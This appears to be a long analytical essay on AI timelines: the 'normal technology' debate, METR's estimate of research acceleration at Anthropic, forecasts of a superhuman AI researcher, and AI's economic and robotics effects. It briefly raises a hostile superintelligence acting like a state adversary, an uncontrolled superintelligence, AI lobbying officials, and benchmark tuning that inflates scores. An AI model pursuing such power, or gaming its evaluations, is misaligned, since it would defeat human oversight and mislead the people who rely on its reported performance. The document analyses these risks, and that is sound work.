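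In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long to develop because today's AI needs far more data than a person does, and that this could change. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles was not convinced. The reader pointed out that learners steer correctly through corners without being taught the movement, even though it feels backwards, so evolution may have supplied much of the skill in advance. The teenagers' example shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years, but not how soon a machine could learn as quickly.

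### Hospitals, courts and AI companies

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. One newer tool, which the company Epic built to predict sepsis, did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms. According to a Carnegie Endowment podcast summary, Kapoor also points to radiologists, who are still in demand.

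The AI Futures Project thinks these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs long meetings, a large contract and staff training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

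Both sides could be right about this, because they are counting different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan has adopted AI but still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

A more serious reply concerns AI companies, which are lightly regulated, know how to use AI, and face few barriers to using each new model to develop the next. The AI Futures Project argues that AI able to do research could reach superintelligence inside such a company while hospitals were still evaluating an earlier product. It could then help remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Besides the companies, the project's forecast relies mainly on governments and armed forces as early users, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military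 AI from their analysis.

They do consider AI that improves AI, and think people will hand over AI development to it gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. They also think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mostly from deployment. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no single moment, but points out that continuous progress can still be very fast.

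How quickly hospitals and courts adopt AI is weak evidence of when a company might build a superintelligence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption and the AI Futures Project is right about research, superintelligence will arrive before transformative AI.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because they don't think anyone can rank different kinds of minds on a single scale of intelligence. They consider power, the ability to change one's environment, to be what matters for society, and humans have always extended theirs with tools. They would therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar objection on his blog, The Technium, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because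 intelligence has more than one dimension.

People who expect rapid progress can accept part of this view. Patel notes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person in history. Patel still expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

To defend the concept of superintelligence, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, and it is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. But a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, so a comparison can be obvious at the extremes even if it is hopeless between near equals.

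The objection counts against definitions that need a single scale, including the AI Futures Project's own definition of superintelligence. It counts much less against TED-AI, since an examiner could compare an AI with the top experts one task at a time. Comparing AI with people who use AI is reasonable as long as the people improve the result. If they stopped adding anything, the AI would perform equally well with or without them.

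Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim that is easier to test. They think few real tasks leave much room to improve on human performance, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may be near a ceiling but sees no reason for the ceiling to be at the human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found amateurs who forecast better than the professional pundits an observer in 1980 might have thought the best possible. A ceiling on forecasting elections would not stop AI from designing better chips. AI no cleverer than the brightest people could still be very powerful if it worked many times faster and a company could run as many copies as it liked.

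### Resilience or restriction

Governments do not know whether AI will remain a normal technology or become a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that preparing for one case can make outcomes worse in the other. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the limit would concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Encouraging open models spreads the benefits of a normal technology but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

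They prefer resilience, which means acting now so that society copes better with surprises later. Phishing is one of their examples. A model that refused to write any email a fraudster could use would be useless for ordinary correspondence, so they would rather rely on spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. They also object on democratic grounds to restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

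The AI Futures Project considers this adequate against ordinary criminals but hopeless against a hostile superintelligence, which it thinks of as an opponent with the resources of a state intelligence agency. If the defenders' own AI were also hostile, they would have no defence at all. The project also doubts that spreading a technology widely helps a government respond to emergencies. For example, governments can tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily when money moves through a few large banks than when it moves through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

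The two camps are closer on policy than this suggests. Both want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason, because slowing one's own defences would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal and adversaries are getting stronger.

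Resilience means noticing an attack, repairing the damage and improving the defences before the next one. Society would have many chances to do that over decades, but might not have even one in a few months. The case for preferring resilience to restriction therefore depends on the forecast that change will be slow.

### Cowen's sluggish half

The economist Tyler Cowen also expects slow change, but more because of the structure of the economy. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026), a summary of an interview, he regards government, non-profits, universities and much of health care as "perpetually sluggish". Together they make up about half of the American economy. He expects AI to save their employees a little time, some of which they will take as leisure. He thinks software, biomedical start-ups and advanced manufacturing will make better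 use of AI, but will shrink relative to the rest of the economy as they become more efficient.

For example, suppose that half of all spending goes to sluggish industries that grow by 1% a year and half to dynamic ones that grow by 3%, so the economy grows by 2%. If AI adds a percentage point to growth in the dynamic half, the economy's growth rises by half a point. For the whole economy to grow by 10%, the dynamic half would have to grow by 19%. As its products got cheaper, people would also tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them. If that share fell to 20%, an extra point of growth there would add only 0.2 points overall.

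Economists call this the Baumol effect. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies it to AI, noting that cheap televisions are a poor substitute for health care or teaching. It also cites work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who extend the point to research, where a few steps that are hard to automate could hold back the rest.

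Cowen's estimate has changed little. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual American growth. He settled on half a point in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), calling it "very much a guess". In the 2026 interview he kept that as his central forecast but said a full point was possible. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would leave the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

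He has two historical reasons for doubting higher figures. North American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, despite enormous changes in technology. When Korea, China and India brought vast numbers of educated people into the world economy, American growth did not speed up, and it was lower than it had been in the 1960s.

The second comparison leaves out the feedback that worries other forecasters. Educating an engineer takes about twenty years, and a better engineer does not make the next one much quicker to educate. Better AI software, however, lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cowen's sluggish half would also hold the economy back much less if AI could do all of its work and its managers allowed it to. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. But Cowen expects people in those jobs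 to use AI; he doubts that their organisations will produce much more as a result.

Other economists share his caution about the medium term. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an article by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Neither Cowen's estimate nor Jones's is a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

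### No gap to plan around

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it is a mistake to ask how long the period between transformative AI and superintelligence will last. The period would have no clear start, because AI would transform one industry at a time, and no clear end, because superintelligence would not be a definite event. Governments would adjust rules as each new use appeared, as they did with electricity, rather than having a limited time in which to act.

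Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will follow the period they describe, and they don't claim that AI will stop improving then. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project guesses from this comparison that they have a delay of 50 to 100 years in mind, though Narayanan and Kapoor have given no figure. It argues that some preparation now would be justified even for a danger that distant, just as earlier action on climate change would have been.

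The essay also presents its account as the median outcome, without giving probabilities for the alternatives. A median leaves plenty of room for faster outcomes, so someone could agree with the whole essay and still want a plan for a gap of two years, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

### Since the results of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three of the others within days. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

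Narayanan and Kapoor had explained a year earlier why such news should not decide the matter. Interest in their essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this strange, because their thesis had never depended on any one model being weak. By the same reasoning, a very strong model does not refute it. Mathematical proofs belong to the first of their four stages, and their forecast is mainly about the other three.

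Narayanan partly explained what would change their minds in his July keynote, where he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. The 2025 essay had already allowed that self-improvement might be possible, but the keynote made it an explicit condition. He added that he was not very worried about it, since nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work. This may well be true of jobs, but it does little to address worries about what a superintelligence might do before employers adopted it. He ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI achieve superintelligence together.

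Narayanan was still arguing this publicly after OpenAI's release. On 9 October the journalist Ezra Klein published an interview with him, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein introduced him as someone who thinks AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that we already have a road map for it. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027.

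Other sceptics have held their positions too. In a November interview with Sahay (2026), *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, the political scientist Henry Farrell still described AI as a "social technology", meaning that, like a market or a bureaucracy, it gives people a compressed and imperfect picture of a complex society. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi had complained in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that writers on AGI treat it as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions. Later in November, Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable", in remarks published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). He was talking about adoption, so the mathematical results don't contradict him.

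Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, is closer to the sceptics on timing than on what to do. When he debated Kokotajlo in late November, they agreed that their estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 were not hugely different, and that even Erdil's lower estimate was high enough that the world needed a plan.

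## Whether automated research speeds up AI progress

People who expect a gap of months base that view on the software feedback loop. Experts brought together by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025 disagreed about how likely automated AI research was to cause a rapid acceleration. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI had already sped up research at one company, Anthropic.

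### METR's estimate

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. It is unclear whether Anthropic stood to gain more from a high estimate or a low one.

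METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

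METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other causes probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. They also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR did report finding no obvious obstacle to further acceleration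 over the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as hinting that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

### One jump or a lasting acceleration

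Much of the recent rise came with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic started using internally in February 2026 and that scored well above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models. If extra computing power produced the jump, progress might later return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have optimised its models more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate the models' scores.

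Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, Mythos could be described as a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that description. Including them raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so outsiders have the most difficulty verifying the scores that best distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

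### Why a 1.7-fold speed-up is so large

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that, on METR's figures, AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (Counted multiplicatively, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Speeding up overall progress this much would take a tool that makes each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training, and researchers speed up only the first. Suppose that software used to provide half of all progress, and that computing power keeps growing as before. If software progress becomes x times as fast, overall progress is 1.7 times as fast when

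0.5x + 0.5 = 1.7

which gives x = 2.4. If software used to provide two thirds of progress, x is a little over 2.

Like Davidson and Houlden, Cotra gives equal weight to labour and to chips for experiments, so software progress rises only with the square root of labour. AI would have to multiply the value of the staff's work by about 4 to 6 to make software progress 2 to 2.4 times as fast. Cotra's own range for the multiple needed to double overall progress is 4 to 9.

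Even that would be enough only at first. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra roughly guesses that Anthropic's staff may by now need to work about ten times as fast, which she compares to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

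Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, which weakens the support this match gives her figure. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and similar surveys had produced badly calibrated answers.

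Controlled experiments have problems too. METR (2026) began a trial of software developers in August 2025 and found that many would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks the trial underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

A third approach starts from the amount of code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself*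 calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

METR's estimate that AI has made software progress 2.4 times as fast, if it is right, is also evidence against the worry that a shortage of chips will stop the loop. In the pessimistic case described earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research input. That would rule out a speed-up of 2.4 times, though METR's range is wide enough to allow for a smaller one. Davidson and Houlden estimated that fully automated research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. Anthropic may already have reached the bottom of that range while people still choose most of the goals, which makes the lowest speed-ups less plausible.

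### Agents, time horizons and pretraining loss

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

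These are real tasks from a leading laboratory, so they are better evidence than most benchmarks. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and may choose easier or harder ones as they learn what agents can do. A few hours is also short for research. If an agent had to complete five such tasks in a row, with a 46% chance of success on each, it would complete all five about 2% of the time.

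Spending on agents is an even weaker measure of results, because it measures only what goes into research. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of it a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, so they presumably find the agents useful. Anthropic has tried to measure who is in charge of the work, and reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

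METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In November METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The trend shows that AI can work alone for longer and longer, and it has steepened, as one would expect if progress were accelerating.

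The trend in time horizons does not show when AI will be able to replace researchers, because nobody knows what time horizon that requires. If it requires a working year, or about 2,000 hours, a horizon of 27 hours would have to double a little over six times, which would take about 22 months at the current rate. Reaching three years would take about six months longer. Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. As early as March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the time horizon for easily checked software work at between a month and several years, but much shorter if the AI had to be highly reliable.

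Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published its loss record, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR calculated from the data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Loss is harder to dispute than survey answers, and this data comes from a different company.

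But a lower loss doesn't show whether the improvement came from an AI's idea, better data or a larger training run. Redwood Research already expected companies to increase their training compute substantially in 2026, mostly in pretraining, and to get large returns from it. The fall in loss is therefore good evidence that progress at OpenAI has sped up, but poor evidence that automated research is the reason.

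### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

At the start of 2026, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was that AI would reach the automated coder milestone in late 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was early 2032. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found in February 2026 that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, the scenario's year-long transition from automated coding to superintelligence would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

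In April, the medians moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave three main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had revised its time-horizon test and found a faster trend, and new models had continued that trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Their medians for TED-AI, the last milestone before superintelligence, moved about a year and a half earlier.

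In August the project added two methods that don't depend on time horizons. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

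All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging but admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. After other adjustments, their median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their ranges were extremely wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

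Less than three months later, because of METR's assessment, all the contributors to the November update came to believe that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which could replace the best human researchers as well as the programmers, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, so the SAR could come only months before TED-AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Lifland and colleagues estimated the SAR's arrival date in several ways.

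| Method | When the SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | 2027 |
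| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method extends progress at its recent pace, which is already above the historical rate, and doesn't assume that automation speeds research up any further. The methods are not fully independent, since several rely on Anthropic's index, its staff's opinions or its classification of tasks. An error in the company's data would therefore affect more than one row of the table.

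The last method is also weak because it keeps only the simulations that match the new estimate, and these are the most unusual ones. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Simulations that reach that speed-up also tend to progress quickly afterwards. If METR's figure is too high, the method selects the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the SAR arrived later.

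The August inputs help explain why a 1.7-times speedup in overall progress seemed so unlikely. Besides Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 for coding, the forecasters had AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 for all research labour. By Cotra's reasoning, multiplying labour by 1.7 speeds up overall progress by only 15–20%. A 1.7-times speedup would require an uplift of about 4 to 6. If uplift started at 2 and uplift minus one doubled every five months, reaching that level would take another eight to twelve months, not three.

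Either AI was already helping much more in August than Lifland and colleagues thought, its usefulness then grew much faster than they expected, or METR's estimate is too high. They explored several possible errors in their model but reached no strong conclusions. Greenblatt had separately expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both forecasts were far below METR's estimate, which is a reason to distrust the old models but also some reason to doubt the new estimate, especially since outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it.

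Mowshowitz thinks some people have revised their forecasts too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks whether forecasters should react so strongly to a few points on one graph.

### Research judgement is hard to check

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, in which somebody has already decided what to do and how to tell whether it worked. AI learns these quickly because a computer can mark thousands of attempts and training can reward the successful ones. Much of research also depends on judgement, such as choosing a question, deciding which experiment deserves scarce chips and noticing when a good result is misleading. It may take months to find out whether a choice was wise, and luck affects the outcome. This may make judgement hard to train,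 in which case people would remain a bottleneck even after AI had taken over the rest of the work.

Anthropic's experience fits this objection. The company reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. In a model Bodkin built in November 2026, assuming that such judgement is hard to check, and so hard to train, moves the arrival of TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month delay is longer than some estimates of the whole gap between transformative AI and superintelligence, but the later date is still little more than two years after the model was built.

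One reply is that AI research is unusually easy to check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu's argument that most of the work of building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into measurements that an AI cannot game. Patel says good measurements already exist. Pretraining loss is one, and others could include how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

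Patel also argues that a method developed for one purpose often works for others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also works well for generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other kinds of work. AI might therefore find better learning methods by working only on things it can measure, and then use those methods to learn other things. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI must practise every skill separately. But Patel chose these examples after they had succeeded. Someone still had to guess which methods were worth testing on a larger scale, and the dispute is about that judgement.

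Wu's objection was partly about data. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can develop without knowing much about other fields. That makes data less of an obstacle than Wu suggests, at least for pretraining. The study of public text provides little evidence about the simulated environments in which AI practises longer tasks.

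Another critic, who uses AI every day at work, told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He expects it to become very good at AI research first, and then to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. How well AI performs in an ordinary office is therefore weak evidence for or against his forecast.

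In one early test of judgement itself, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, according to preliminary results from P-Zero Research mentioned by the AI Futures Project. The tasks had verifiable answers, so the result suggests that AI can learn judgement where somebody can check it. The test doesn't show whether AI can also learn it for questions without verifiable answers.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

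The next few models should show whether the acceleration is temporary. If the jump in early 2026 came from one unusually large model, scores on the capabilities index should return to rising at about their old rate. If AI is driving progress and the effect compounds, scores should rise faster with each generation. A steady pace of about twice the old rate would be harder to interpret. It could still produce an SAR in 2027, according to the simplest of the AI Futures Project's methods, but it would weaken the case for an explosion afterwards.

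METR could also repeat its assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If companies with different models and benchmarks showed a similar speed-up, tuning to Anthropic's own index would be an unlikely explanation. METR (2026) had already argued in July that the laboratories could release more data relevant to self-improvement, and called the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its analysis. Companies could publish the size of that effect without revealing the algorithms.

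A company could measure how much AI helps by giving its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams some months before the others. The other teams would still have older models, so few people would have a reason to refuse. Comparing what the teams discovered would give better evidence than asking them how much AI helped. The company could repeat the trial, varying how much computing power teams have for experiments, to find out how far extra labour can replace chips.

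Judgement would take longer to test. AI systems and experienced researchers could each rank a list of proposed projects. The company could then run a random selection, including some that both had ranked low, and compare the results with the rankings a year later. If AI chose as well as the best researchers, the main reason for preferring Bodkin's later date would disappear. However, if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, an SAR could exist before the results came in.

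## How quickly ability changes the economy and the physical world

Even if an AI company has a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, most people may still be working much as they do now. AI could transform the economy before superintelligence arrives or only afterwards, depending on how quickly employers buy AI, reorganise their work around it and use it to control machines. By autumn 2026, AI companies were selling far more than most forecasters had expected, and robots were improving quickly, but AI had not yet greatly affected output or employment.

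### Sales and use at work

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By July the two companies were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year.

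Revenue also exceeded the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Lifland and Kokotajlo updated their comparison in July and found that overall progress on the scenario's measures was only about 75% as fast as predicted. AI has therefore brought in more revenue than predicted while improving more slowly, which supports Christiano's argument that AI becomes valuable well before it can do everything.

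Still, $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output. Davidson thought AI would probably be adding at least $3 trillion a year by the time any AI could disempower humanity. If customers gain three times what they pay, AI was adding $300 billion a year in July 2026. That figure would have to double about every five months to reach $3 trillion by the end of 2027. If superintelligence arrived by then, AI could easily still be adding less than $3 trillion a year.

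AI use at work has grown less dramatically. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. He forecast 12% by 2027, which implies that use doubles roughly every two years. If that rate continued, AI would assist with half of all work tasks around the start of 2032, though a person may still do most of the work in an assisted task.

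Few firms had seen much effect on their profits from AI by 2025. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, though many large corporations said it had cut costs in particular departments. A saving in one department may be too small to show in a whole company's accounts. The survey predates the models of 2026, so it may understate what firms gain now.

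### AI compared with electricity and computers

Growth accounting allows a rough comparison with earlier technologies. In one field study that Baily and colleagues cite, call-centre workers became 14% more productive when they used AI. If AI helped equally with every task it assisted, and those tasks were of average length, the share of working time saved by the end of 2025 would be

0.057 × (1 − 1/1.14) ≈ 0.7%

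This averages a little over 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared. The table compares it with the estimates that Crafts and Woltjer collected for the United States.

| Technology | Years since it became available | Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1899–1919 | 17 to 37, from Edison's first power supply | 0.10 |
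| Computers and communications, 1974–1995 | 15 to 36, from the microchip | 0.77 |
| Generative AI, to the end of 2025 | 0 to 3, from ChatGPT | about 0.2 (rough calculation) |

On these assumptions, AI raised productivity more in its first three years than electricity did two or three decades after Edison, but less than computers did at a similar age. Electricity needed wires, motors and eventually new factories, but office workers can use AI on computers their employers already own.

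The result depends heavily on the 14% figure. In another experiment, programmers finished a task almost 56% faster with AI. A gain that large across all assisted tasks would bring AI's contribution close to that of computers. But workers may take some of the saved time as leisure, as Cowen expects, and employers probably try AI first where it is likely to help. The historical figures also include improvements in making the equipment, which the calculation for AI leaves out.

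Kishtainy noted in December 2025 that people were already calling AI's modest contribution a "productivity paradox". The calculation suggests that a modest contribution is to be expected, because when AI assists with about one task in eighteen and makes those tasks somewhat quicker, the effect is too small to stand out in national statistics. The effect would be much larger if AI did whole jobs, or if firms redesigned their work around it.

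### Robots in factories and kitchens

Physical work is harder to automate because software alone cannot do it. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. Google DeepMind tried it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a humanoid robot picked up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers with a 96% success rate.

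The trial was a proof of concept for one of the many jobs in a car factory. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the robot's cost with a worker's. The 96% success rate may also be too low. If it applies to each bracket, and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only about two thirds of the containers without a mistake, and somebody would have to check them all.

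The same model is less reliable at some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. That is rapid progress, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time is still too unreliable for a cleaning job.

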